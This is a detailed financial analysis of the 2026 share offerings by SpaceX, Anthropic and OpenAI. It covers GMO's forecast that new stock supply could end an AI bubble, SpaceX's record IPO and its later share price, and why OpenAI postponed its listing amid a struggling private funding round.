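Robert Buckland, a former Citigroup strategist, told the Bloomberg columnist that "the glut's just begun." More than two decades earlier, he had described how buybacks and takeovers were removing more stock from the market than companies were adding. The three companies, together worth about $4 trillion, would enlarge the US market by 6%, but only after a long shortage of new stock. Before the crash that began in 2000, by contrast, technology companies had already been selling a lot of stock for some time.

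Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and a former finance professor, sees bulk selling by companies and their early backers as a sign that shares may be overpriced, because these sellers know a great deal about what the shares are worth. He uses four signs to recognise a bubble, including overvaluation and heavy issuance. In February 2026 he did not think there was a bubble, but he sounded the alarm in the week of SpaceX's IPO, Fortune (2026) reported. By November he put the chance that an AI bubble already existed at 70% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*).

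Lamont called the new shares "a symptom of overpricing" in The News International's *Anthropic and SpaceX IPOs flood US stock market with new supply* (2026). Malcolm Baker, co-author of the study of US share issues from 1927 to 1996, made a similar point in June, noting that earlier issuance records were set in 1929 and 2000. If they are right, the price multiplier hardly matters, because overpriced stocks would fall even if new shares had no effect on prices, and cancelling an offering would not protect their owners.

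Each time one of the new companies releases more stock, index funds have to sell a little of their other holdings to buy it. Rob Arnott, founder of the investment firm Research Affiliates, told Wittenstein and Ren that this would put "drip, drip pressure" on other stocks and open a valuation gap between new companies and old ones. His forecast was mainly about how the market's value is divided among companies, so it could come true even in a rising market.

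### GMO's argument

GMO manages more than $80 billion. Its co-founder, Jeremy Grantham, is known for warning of the dot-com crash and the 2008 crisis, in both cases early. He has been pessimistic about US stocks for more than a decade, during which they mostly rose.

The most detailed case for a large fall was in GMO's letter to investors for the third quarter of 2026. In the letter, *A Catalyst for the AI Bubble Break*, Inker and Pease (2026) asked whether a rising supply of stock, rather than fading demand for AI, could end the boom. Ben Inker, who co-heads asset allocation at GMO, explained the argument on a podcast in October. 龙 quoted him at length in *GMO高管：股票超供和AI基建放缓，将共同引爆这轮AI泡沫*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

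Inker accepts that AI will change the world, but he argues that railways did too, and investors still lost money on them. He says the first line from London to Manchester was very profitable, but by the end of the railway boom there were six, and none of them made money. He expects AI to be just as competitive, because customers already switch between models from one task to the next. He also argues that AI has to be cheap for everyone to use it, and that cheap things are rarely very profitable.

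That would make AI stocks overpriced, but overpriced stocks can stay that way for years. Inker then argues that bubbles often end for reasons other than bad news about the technology. When the dot-com bubble burst, nobody had yet shown that internet traffic was growing more slowly than its promoters claimed. Investors in 2026 might likewise sell before anyone knew how profitable AI would be.

Inker thought the new shares could prompt investors to sell. For decades, buybacks had shrunk the supply of US stock by about 1% a year, providing steady demand. Now SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI were going to add stock on an unprecedented scale. About $2 trillion of SpaceX shares alone would become eligible for sale within 12 months. SpaceX had arranged for insiders' shares to become sellable in stages, which would spread out the sales without reducing the total. Inker took this as a sign that its managers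 knew how large the shock could be.

GMO also argued, following the inelastic markets hypothesis, that funds that stay close to an index hold little spare cash, so they must sell other stocks to buy new ones. A Taiwanese news report on GMO's letter, *GMO 警告：巨量新股供應恐壓抑市場報酬逾兩成* (方, 2026), cited a Bank of America survey in which institutions' stock holdings were near a five-year high and their cash was fairly low. In June, Deutsche Bank had told its clients that investors' stock holdings were still modest. If the Bank of America survey is a good guide, investors had less room for new shares by September than Deutsche Bank had supposed.

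Inker based his forecast on a rule of thumb from past data. For every 1% that IPOs add to the market's value, stocks return about 4 percentage points less than normal that year. New supply was about 2.5% to 4% of the market in 1999 and 2000, and it had never exceeded 4% in a year. Inker expected the three companies to add 6% to 7.5% in about 12 months. At 6%, returns would be 24 points below normal. If stocks gain about 6% in a normal year, that would mean a fall of 18%, the figure Inker mentioned.

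Inker also described a worse case, in which a shortage of computing power turns into a glut. He estimated that training new models takes up about half of AI computing. If developers decided they were training too much and cut that share to 10%, they would free up a lot of capacity. Old data centers might not be worth running, some of their owners would default on their debts, and stocks could fall by 35% to 50%. Most of that damage would come from the glut, so a crash of this size would not show that he was right about the new shares.

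### How GMO's estimate changed

By late November, news reports, including one in The News International, were giving a different GMO estimate, that stocks could fall 15% to 20% over the next 30 months if investors eventually sold about 35% of SpaceX's shares and 40% of Anthropic's.

| When | New supply | Period | Effect on US stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| September (letter) | About 5% of the market a year, from SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI | 18 months | Returns about 20% below normal |
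| October (podcast) | 6% to 7.5% of the market, from the same three companies | About 12 months | Returns 24 points below normal at 6% |
| Late November | 35% of SpaceX's shares and 40% of Anthropic's | 30 months | Down 15% to 20% |

The September and October estimates use the same rule, 4 points for each 1% of new supply, which gives 20 points for 5% and 24 points for 6%. In the breakdown of the total, SpaceX's unlocked shares were worth about 1% of the market, and Anthropic and OpenAI together about 5%. The 1% for SpaceX fits the later assumption about sales, because 35% of $2 trillion is $700 billion, or 1% of $70 trillion. GMO therefore seems to have counted only the SpaceX shares it expected investors to sell, but the entire value of Anthropic and OpenAI.

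The main change by late November was that OpenAI had put off its IPO until 2027. If OpenAI accounted for half of the 5%, removing it leaves new supply of 3.5% to 5%. Inker's rule then gives returns 14 to 20 points below normal, very close to the new estimate.

The figures match only if Anthropic is still counted at its full value. Yardeni expected Anthropic to list at $1 trillion to $1.75 trillion, and 40% of that is $400 billion to $700 billion. With SpaceX's $700 billion added, investors would sell $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion of stock, or 1.6% to 2% of the market. Under Inker's rule, the market would fall 6 to 8 points. For those sales to cause a 15% to 20% fall, they would have to lower prices two to three times as much as the rule implies. GMO may also have been counting other supply, such as share sales by Alphabet and other listed companies.

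"Down 15% to 20%" could mean a shortfall from normal gains, as in GMO's earlier estimates, or an outright fall. Stocks that normally gain 6% a year would gain about 16% in 30 months, so a shortfall of 15% to 20% would leave the market roughly where it started. An outright fall would mean a shortfall of more than 30 points, which is larger than in October even though there are fewer new shares. The first reading fits GMO's earlier work better, but the news reports described a fall.

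### Does the past support GMO's rule?

GMO's rule changed during 2026. Early in the year, GMO calculated that each 1% IPOs added to the market was associated with a 7.5% lower return over the following 12 months, according to a reposted news column, *OpenAI, SpaceX and other IPOs could break the S&P 500*. By October, the figure was 4 points in the same year the shares were added. The change may reflect a different period, a better measure of supply or another good reason. But with 6% of new supply, the old rule gives a shortfall of 45 points and the new one 24, so the choice of rule matters more than any of the assumptions about who will sell.

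The best evidence on large supply comes from 1999 and 2000, which were part of the same bubble. With new supply of 2.5% to 4%, Inker's rule predicts returns 10 to 16 points below normal in each year. The S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, fell by about 10% in 2000, which fits the rule well. But it rose by about 20% in 1999, so the rule was off by more than 20 points. An investor who sold at the start of 1999 because of the coming IPOs would eventually have been right, but would have missed that year's gain first.

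Inker was also applying the rule to more supply than there had been in any past year. Nobody knows whether the effect stays at 4 points per 1% when supply reaches 6% or 7.5%. It could grow as willing buyers run out, or shrink because high prices lead companies elsewhere to stop selling.

The rule also probably exaggerates the early effect of a company that, like SpaceX, sells only 4% of its shares when it lists. It counts the full value that IPOs add to the market as supply, and companies in the past usually sold a larger fraction of their shares when they listed. SpaceX added $1.77 trillion, or 2.5% of the market, but raised only $75 billion. Under the rule, its listing would cause a shortfall of 10 points. Gabaix's method, which counts the money raised, gives a fall of about 0.5% even with a multiplier of 5. The exaggeration should shrink as SpaceX's float grows.

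Reverse causation is the most serious objection. If companies sell stock when it is overpriced, as Lamont believes and Baker and Wurgler argued before him, the rule could predict returns fairly well, but we couldn't infer from it how the new shares affected prices. Shareholders could still get poor returns, but the objection weakens the claim that the IPOs themselves would break the bubble.

### Where the forecasters really disagreed

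| Forecaster | Supply counted | Share of a $70 trillion market | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yardeni | $200 billion raised by the three companies | 0.3% | Little |
| Gabaix | $200 billion raised by the three companies | 0.3% | Loss of about 1.4% |
| Goldman Sachs, for 2026 | $1.1 trillion issued minus $1.3 trillion bought back | −0.3% | Market can cope |
| Goldman Sachs, by 2027 | $1 trillion of shares that become tradable | 1.4% | Harder to absorb |
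| GMO, late November | $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion of shares sold | 1.6% to 2% | Down 15% to 20% |
| GMO, October | SpaceX's unlocked shares plus most or all of the other two companies | 6% to 7.5% | Returns at least 24 points below normal |

In June, the forecasters disagreed mostly about what to count. By November they disagreed less about this, because GMO's assumptions about sales were not far from Goldman's $1 trillion, but they still disagreed about how much each sale would move prices. At a multiplier of 5, the highest that seems reasonable, sales of $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion would lower the market by 8% to 10%, and only if none of the sellers put their money back into stocks. GMO's forecast of a 15% to 20% fall therefore looks too high for the effect of supply alone, though it is more plausible for an overpriced market in which supply is one of several problems.

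OpenAI's postponement is a rough test of these explanations, though OpenAI had its own reasons to wait. If new shares push prices down, the delay should have helped the market, and the pressure should return when OpenAI lists. If new shares are only a symptom of high prices, the delay would not have helped, and it might be a sign that investors' enthusiasm was fading. GMO's latest forecast will take longer to judge because its 30 months run until the spring of 2029.

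## How did SpaceX's offering go?

SpaceX easily sold all the shares it offered in June 2026, but they were trading below the $135 offering price by mid-July and were still slightly below it in early December. The sale is evidence of whether investors had the cash, and the later price of how much they wanted to own SpaceX once they could trade it.

### The sale

SpaceX lowered its target valuation from more than $2 trillion to $1.8 trillion in late May after consulting investors, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s $75 billion IPO is well oversubscribed as order books close*. It then fixed the price at $135 before the roadshow and refused to change it. Investors had therefore already bargained the price down in private, earlier than usual.

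The base offering raised $75 billion. Including the over-allotment option, SpaceX sold 638.9 million shares and reported gross proceeds of about $85.7 billion. S&P Global (2026) gives $86.2 billion, which is the number of shares multiplied by $135. The difference of about half a billion dollars may be the banks' fee.

The previous record for a US offering was the $25 billion that the Chinese online retailer Alibaba raised in 2014. The world record was the $29.4 billion that Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, raised in 2019 (Quartz, 2026). By S&P Global's count, there have been only two years since 2001 in which all US IPOs together raised more than SpaceX did.

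Buyers also accepted a valuation of $1.77 trillion, about 40% above the $1.25 trillion SpaceX was valued at in February, when it took over xAI. The increase was about 27% if the shares that Musk had not yet earned are excluded.

### How much demand was there?

Investors ordered more than $350 billion of stock, nearly five times the base offering, according to *SpaceX’s Record IPO Is Said to Draw Over $350 Billion in Demand* (Lipschultz, Kniazhevich and Ludlow, 2026). Institutions ordered more than $250 billion and individuals more than $100 billion. Some earlier reports gave the total as $250 billion, apparently because they counted only institutions or because orders were still arriving. The reported figure for individuals rose from $70 billion to $100 billion on 11 June alone, according to Bloomberg (2026).

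An order book like this exaggerates demand. Investors who expect to receive only part of their order have a reason to ask for more than they want. A fund that wants $1 billion of stock and expects to get a quarter of its order will ask for $4 billion. SpaceX's institutional buyers received roughly $60 billion of the $250 billion they ordered, or about a quarter. If they had all expected this and inflated their orders to match, they would have received all the stock they wanted.

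The fixed price made the order book even less informative, because the orders showed only how many shares investors wanted at $135, not how many they would want at a higher or lower price.

The first day of trading is better evidence of demand. The shares opened at $150 and closed at $160.95, so buyers paid well over the offer price. SpaceX could probably have sold the whole offering at a slightly higher price.

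### Who bought the shares?

Most of the stock went to institutions. About 70% of their shares, worth roughly $42 billion, went to sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, and to long-only investors, which buy stocks to hold them and do not bet on falling prices. Companies like such owners because they are less likely than hedge funds to sell right away. Nearly a third of the firms that placed orders received nothing.

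BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, ordered about $5 billion of shares. This was nearly as much as the $5.5 billion that the chip maker Cerebras raised in the year's biggest IPO until then, according to The Next Web's *BlackRock ordered $5 billion in SpaceX shares* (2026). Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and the Kuwait Investment Authority each ordered between $1 billion and $5 billion, and Qatar's fund was also likely to commit a large amount, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Draws Billions in Orders From Middle East Funds* (2026). These funds probably received less than they ordered, though Bloomberg reported that many large institutions got more than $1 billion each.

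Individuals received about 20% of the shares, worth $15 billion. SpaceX had considered giving them as much as 30%, according to *SpaceX IPO draws more than $70b in retail orders* (Reuters, in The Financial Express, 2026). Individuals got about 15 cents of stock for every dollar they ordered, compared with about 24 cents for institutions. SpaceX let its banks reserve up to 5% of the shares for certain employees and people its executives chose, so the institutions' share may have been a little under 80%.

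SpaceX spread the retail shares thinly. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Investors at US Brokers Got at Least One IPO Share* (2026) reported that every eligible customer who asked for stock through Robinhood, Charles Schwab, Fidelity, SoFi or E\*TRADE received at least one share. In Britain, about 100,000 people bought £271 million of stock, an average of about £2,700 each, according to Interactive Investor's *SpaceX IPO*. People who applied for up to $2,700 got the full amount, and those who applied for more could receive at most 1,000 shares. SpaceX also offered stock to individuals in the European Union, Japan and Australia.

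The list of buyers does not show whether SpaceX's offering drained money from other American stocks, as some feared it would. A Kuwaiti fund may have paid out of oil revenue, and a British saver out of a bank account, but either could also have sold Microsoft shares to raise the cash.

### How much of SpaceX is AI?

AI accounted for about a sixth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025 but most of its investment. The breakdown comes from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). "Connectivity" is mainly Starlink, the satellite internet service.

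| $ billion | Space | Connectivity | AI | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | 4.1 | 11.4 | 3.2 | 18.7 |
| Operating profit or loss, 2025 | −0.7 | 4.4 | −6.4 | −2.6 |
| Spending on equipment and buildings, 2025 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 12.7 | 20.7 |
| Revenue, January to March 2026 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| Operating profit or loss, January to March 2026 | −0.7 | 1.2 | −2.5 | −1.9 |
| Spending on equipment and buildings, January to March 2026 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 7.7 | 10.1 |

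AI accounted for 61% of SpaceX's spending on equipment and buildings in 2025 and 76% in the first quarter of 2026. The AI business's losses were growing too, and at the first quarter's rate they would reach almost $10 billion in a year.

SpaceX's AI business includes the social network X, so not all of its revenue comes from AI. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) noted that X and xAI together brought in about a third less in the first quarter than Twitter alone had in the quarter before Musk bought it. At its full rate, the computing contract signed with Anthropic in May would bring in nearly five times the AI business's 2025 revenue, but as rent for data centers rather than sales of SpaceX's own AI.

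The rocket business made an operating loss in 2025 because it spent $3.0 billion developing Starship, a giant reusable rocket. Without that cost, it would have made an operating profit of about $2.3 billion.

The offer price valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion, about 95 times its annual revenue and 400 times the operating profit of Connectivity, its only profitable business. Current results don't come close to supporting that valuation. Buyers were paying for growth in Starlink and for plans such as data centers in orbit, which SpaceX expected to begin deploying as early as 2028. The research firm Morningstar thought the shares were worth $63, less than half the offer price.

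### What happened to the share price?

The price rose by two-thirds in three days of trading and then lost the whole gain within a month.

| Date in 2026 | Price | Compared with the $135 offer price | Gain or loss by 4 December for someone who bought then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June, first trade | $150.00 | +11% | −12% |
| 12 June, close | $160.95 | +19% | −18% |
| 16 June, high | $225.64 | +67% | −41% |
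| 23 June, shortly after opening | $147.11 | +9% | −10% |
| 15 July | $134.00 | −1% | −1% |
| 28 October | $145.23 | +8% | −9% |
| 27 November, before the market opened | $127.44 | −6% | +4% |
| 4 December, close | about $132 | −2% | |

SpaceX's shares peaked at $225, according to *The Mega-IPO Era Is Rewiring Equity Market Structure* (2026), a market commentary, and ABC News' *Why has SpaceX stock continued to fall?* (2026). The company was briefly worth more than Microsoft or Amazon. A week after the peak, the shares dipped to $147.11, according to Combs (2026) in *Elon Musk's SpaceX erases gains since red-hot debut on US stock market*. They recovered to about $170 by the end of June.

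The shares first fell below the offer price on 15 July, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026). They were back above it in late October but below it again by late November, when EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026) gave a price of $127.44. They then rose 6% when the market reopened after Thanksgiving. The figures in EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026) imply a close of about $132 on Friday 4 December.

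The small float helps to explain the jump in June. Investors could trade only about 4.9% of the company, worth $86 billion at the offer price, while roughly $264 billion of orders had gone unfilled. Even if only a fifth of that amount was real demand, it would have meant $53 billion of buying, and the people who owned the tradable shares had just bought them and mostly did not want to sell. Lipschultz and colleagues had expected something like this, because many of Musk's fans received few shares or none.

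Individuals bought heavily. On 12 June the trading firm Citadel Securities recorded its largest day of net buying by retail investors, 50% above the previous record, according to *The Mega-IPO Era Is Rewiring Equity Market Structure*. The commentary put average trading at about 80 million shares a day in the first weeks. At that pace, trading volume equaled the whole float every eight trading days.

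Dominic Pappalardo, a strategist at Morningstar Wealth, told ABC News that demand had surged while the supply of stock was limited, and that the price fell when demand subsided. The timing supports this explanation. Lock-ups still barred most early owners from selling in July, so the number of shares available to trade was the same at $134 as at $225. New supply therefore cannot have caused the fall.

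However, investors may have been selling because they expected more shares to reach the market. The first lock-ups were due to end after SpaceX reported its results in August. Valor Equity Partners, an early backer, owned about 4% of SpaceX, a stake worth almost $70 billion at the offer price (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX IPO*). That was nearly as much as the whole base offering.

The Reuters story in The Straits Times also attributed the fall partly to investors' concern about debt-funded AI spending and the possible effect of higher interest rates on already expensive technology stocks. Daniela Hathorn, an analyst at the trading firm Capital.com, told Reuters that investors seemed to be taking profits and reassessing the valuation. SpaceX's addition to the Nasdaq 100 index in July did not stop the fall, because investors already knew that index funds would have to buy the stock.

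### Did investors have the money?

The offering succeeded in raising cash. Investors paid for every share SpaceX offered, including the extra shares for the banks, at a valuation far above February's. SpaceX also borrowed $25 billion by selling bonds in June, so it raised about $111 billion in one month. SpaceX kept all of this money when its share price fell in July, because investors who bought in the offering and later sold at a loss have no claim on the company.

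The share price reflects what the shares were worth to the people trading them. By December, one more share was worth a little less than $135 to someone deciding whether to buy it. At $132 a share, SpaceX was valued at about $1.7 trillion, well above the $1.25 trillion of February. Investors had lost confidence in the mid-June prices far more than in the company.

The later prices also weaken the complaint that SpaceX sold its shares too cheaply. A week after the debut, Fortune (2026) argued that SpaceX had given up a huge sum by letting favored investors buy at $135. At the first day's close, the shares it had sold were worth about $16.6 billion more than buyers had paid, a larger sum than its AI business spent on equipment and buildings in 2025. But by 15 July, the shares were trading slightly below the offer price. A higher offer price would have raised more cash for SpaceX in June and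 left its new shareholders with larger losses by December.

SpaceX's share price after the offering mattered to its rivals at least as much as the offering itself. Dina wrote just before the pricing that SpaceX's trading would set the benchmark for OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that sells only 4% of its shares will usually want to sell more later, and so will its employees and early backers. They all depend on what investors will pay once the initial excitement fades.

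### How do very large IPOs usually do in their first year?

Very large IPOs usually have a weak first year. DeBusschere, Herlihy and colleagues (2026) at 22V Research sorted 626 US offerings since 2000 by size and found that the smaller ones tended to do better over a year. The seven companies in the largest group, each worth more than $50 billion, had a median one-year return of −31.9%, according to a table in 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Is Already Pulling Back From Its High* (2026). One exception was the chip designer Arm, whose shares doubled in their first year.

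The comparison with smaller companies may be somewhat unfair. 22V took its offerings from the S&P 1500, an index that small companies generally enter only after they have done fairly well. If the sample leaves out many small companies that failed, small IPOs will look better than they were. The result for the largest companies would still be poor, but it is based on only seven of them.

Other counts also find weak returns, though milder ones:

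| Who counted | Offerings | Result after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 22V Research | 7 US companies worth more than $50 billion | Median return of −31.9% |
| Truist, a US bank | 30 large technology companies | Median return of −9%, with 43% showing a gain |
| Trace Cohen, a venture capital investor | 127 technology companies backed by venture capital | Median return of −6% |
| Stocktwits | 10 largest US offerings of the past decade | 7 lost money |

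The Miami Herald reported the figures from Truist and Cohen, and Asianet Newsable reported those from Stocktwits. *How To Think About IPOs in 2026*, written by Shipp for the brokerage LPL, looked at 30 years of selected offerings of various sizes and found that a slight majority lost money in their first year. That is much closer to an even chance than the largest companies' record.

The same famous companies probably appear in several of these counts, so the counts can't be added together as if they were independent. Timing also affects the results. Two of the worst performers in the Stocktwits list, the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi and the electric truck maker Rivian, went public in 2021, shortly before technology stocks fell heavily. Owners prefer to sell when prices are high, so a group of large IPOs will tend to include many from the end of a boom.

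Investors' losses also depended on the price they paid. By 4 December, those who received SpaceX shares in the offering had lost 2%, while those who bought at the first day's close had lost 18%. Most individuals who wanted a large holding were in the second group, because SpaceX had filled only a small part of their orders.

SpaceX's first six months were not unusually bad by either measure. Truist found that all 30 technology companies it studied fell sharply from a high point during their first year, with a median fall of 54%. SpaceX fell about 44% from its June high to the price of 27 November. Facebook did worse after its 2012 IPO. Fortune (2026) noted that its shares were trading at half their initial price three months later, yet by June 2026 the company, now called Meta, was worth $1.51 trillion.

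Before SpaceX listed, Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX, Anthropic, OpenAI Can Rewrite History for Megacap IPOs* (2026) suggested that the usual pattern for very large IPOs might not apply, because these companies were so large that they would quickly make up a significant part of the main stock indexes. SpaceX's first six months of trading gave little support to that idea, though its first full year doesn't end until June 2027. If the stock is below $135 then, it will have followed the pattern of most earlier very large IPOs, including those in years when few people worried that the market was short of money.

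## Why did OpenAI put off its offering?

By late June 2026, less than three weeks after announcing its confidential filing, OpenAI was leaning toward a listing in 2027. Waiting was then largely its own choice, reportedly based on price. By the autumn it had less choice, because private investors hesitated to buy even $20 billion of its stock at its asking price.

### From the June filing to "not 2026"

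The New York Times reported on 25 June that OpenAI might wait until 2027 to go public. Its advisers had warned that recent swings in technology stocks could make individual investors less keen on the IPO, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026). SpaceX's shares had just fallen by about a third in a week, although they were still above the offer price. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, about 17% more than the $852 billion of the March funding round. He had reportedly rejected an earlier listing at a lower price, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026).

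OpenAI put off its offering before it had set a date or held the early meetings at which companies sound out investors, so nobody had yet turned its shares down. The advisers were predicting demand, and Altman apparently preferred to wait rather than accept less.

The news still surprised some people who had counted on a 2026 listing. Shares in SoftBank, which expected to own about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, fell as much as 13%.

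Altman first ruled out 2026 on the record on 11 September, telling Fortune it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of "everything happening with safety". Earlier that week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and others then called for a slowdown (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Altman said OpenAI had a lot to do first, including work on safety and on how the industry and governments could cooperate. He said it would list when the business was ready and the mood in society was right, and that it felt no pressure to hurry.

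The claim that markets had nothing to do with the delay comes from the headline of Garfinkle (2026), *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. Altman does not mention markets in the remarks Fortune quoted. Garfinkle took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether it was easier to talk about an apocalyptic future than about present concerns.

Safety concerns also don't fully explain the delay. OpenAI was already leaning toward 2027 eleven weeks before the interview, so the alarm in September can't have been the original reason, though it may have settled the matter. Anthropic, the company Coxon had just left, faced the same outcry and still listed in November.

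In early November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). By 1 December the target was the first half of that year. Altman had already said in September that the offering would not happen in 2026, so the only news was a more precise date, though *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) presented it as a delay.

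### The private round of autumn 2026

While it waited, OpenAI tried to sell shares privately. This funding round measures demand better than the advisers' warnings do, because investors had to decide whether to buy at a stated price. OpenAI published no account of the round, so the details come from people who spoke anonymously to the Financial Times, Bloomberg, Reuters and The Wall Street Journal.

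| Date in 2026 | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| March, previous round | $122 billion raised | $852 billion |
| September | $30 billion sought | At least $1.4 trillion |
| Late October | $30 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
| 30 October | About $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
| 6 November | About $11 billion received | $1.25 trillion |
| 1 December | Up to $20 billion sought, with more time to commit | $1.25 trillion |

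The Financial Times first reported the smaller target on 30 October, and on 1 December it reported that OpenAI was struggling to reach even that. The December report drew on six people familiar with the fundraising, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). Two investors put the starting valuation higher, at $1.5 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). OpenAI had therefore lowered its valuation by 11% to 17%.

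Some investors reduced their commitments because AI stocks were falling. On 30 October, OpenAI's deadline for commitments, the Nasdaq index dropped 2.9%, leaving it 7.8% below its record close earlier that month, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). Investors doubted that the heavy spending on data centers would pay off. They also worried about stricter regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026).

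OpenAI did find some prominent buyers. The investment firms Coatue and T. Rowe Price took part in the first $11 billion, according to 凤凰网's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of Bloomberg's report. SoftBank and MGX, a state-backed fund from the United Arab Emirates, invested again. The Financial Times had expected investors from the Emirates to be the largest backers, in a deal that would also give OpenAI an option to lease computing capacity there. Their investment may be weaker evidence of the stock's appeal than a pension fund's would be, since they may also have valued OpenAI as a tenant.

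OpenAI also hoped to sell shares to wealthy individuals through banks, as it had done in March. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of the adviser's wealthy clients were interested, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. One adviser's clients are a small sample, but OpenAI probably wouldn't have extended the deadline if the round had been filling easily.

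The $1.25 trillion valuation was still high, at 47% above the March valuation, although HedgeCo's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) noted that it included the new money. Investors objected more to that increase over eight months than to OpenAI itself. OpenAI had found buyers for 14% of the company at the March valuation but for just under 1% at $1.25 trillion. The two rounds are not directly comparable, because three large companies supplied most of the March money and part of it was conditional.

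Selling the same 4.2% stake as SpaceX in an IPO, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, would have needed buyers for about $52 billion of stock, nearly five times what OpenAI had received by early November. The stock market might have supplied that much, because it has far more buyers than a private round and they can resell their shares easily. But two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improved.

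### Revenue and losses

Investors also had trouble working out how much OpenAI was earning. AI companies like to report annualized revenue, which is a recent period's sales projected over a full year. In September news outlets put OpenAI's at $70 billion. By October the figure was $50 billion, although sales had not fallen.

*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) attributes the difference to sales through cloud providers. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. OpenAI had prepared the $70 billion figure for investors who wanted to compare the two companies using Anthropic's method.

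Both methods comply with US accounting rules and leave OpenAI with the same amount of cash, but the choice between them affects how expensive the stock looks. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, investors would be paying 20 times annualized revenue if that revenue is counted as $70 billion, but 28 times if it is counted as $50 billion. According to Landymore, the episode made investors more skeptical of OpenAI's figures.

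The quarterly figures are more reliable. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The Financial Times reported a loss of about $13.5 billion including stock-based pay, which probably accounts for most of the difference. Based on the larger loss, OpenAI spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic's operating loss in the same quarter was roughly $567 million.

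Then revenue growth apparently stopped. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, the Wall Street Journal reported on 4 December that annualized revenue had been about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below OpenAI's internal target. That implies a target of around $62 billion. Landymore (2026) added in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that customers had not increased their spending on OpenAI's products.

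The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. But OpenAI released the model only on 17 November, so its reception cannot explain why revenue was flat in October. The November figure may also be a little low. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*, OpenAI had mistakenly deducted too little from most users' allowances when they used the new model, so subscribers could use it more before they had to pay extra. OpenAI announced on 25 November that it had fixed the mistake.

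OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and diversifying its business, pointing to its advertising and cybersecurity products. It told the Financial Times that its annualized revenue had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter and that its business from companies had doubled. It also reported 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of whom pay.

The growth figure is plausible. If annualized revenue rose by 70% to $50 billion, it began the quarter at about $29 billion. The midpoint is about $40 billion a year, or $10 billion a quarter, which matches the reported revenue. But the flat period came after the third quarter ended in September, so OpenAI's reply does not contradict the Journal's report.

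Two flat months are too few to establish a trend, particularly after such a steep rise, but they matter because OpenAI was asking investors to pay for much more growth. It had told them to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. If sales stayed at their November level, revenue in 2027 would be less than half the forecast.

### A shortage of capital, doubts about OpenAI or a free choice?

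A shortage of capital does not seem to explain the delay, because investors had money for other AI companies. SpaceX raised about $86 billion shortly before The New York Times reported on OpenAI's plans. In November, Anthropic sold $81 billion of stock while OpenAI was failing to fill a round a quarter of that size.

A narrower shortage is more plausible. OpenAI and Anthropic draw on similar investors, and Reuters had reported that this was why OpenAI wanted to close its round before Anthropic listed. Some funds may have held money back for Anthropic. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI".

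If that had been the main obstacle, the round should have become easier to fill once Anthropic had allocated its shares and investors knew how much cash they had left. It was still open on 1 December, but less than two weeks had passed, including Thanksgiving. Anthropic may also have hurt OpenAI by comparison, because investors could now buy a rival with far smaller losses at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. That was well below the $2 trillion they had once expected, and The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026) noted that the lower price put more pressure on OpenAI.

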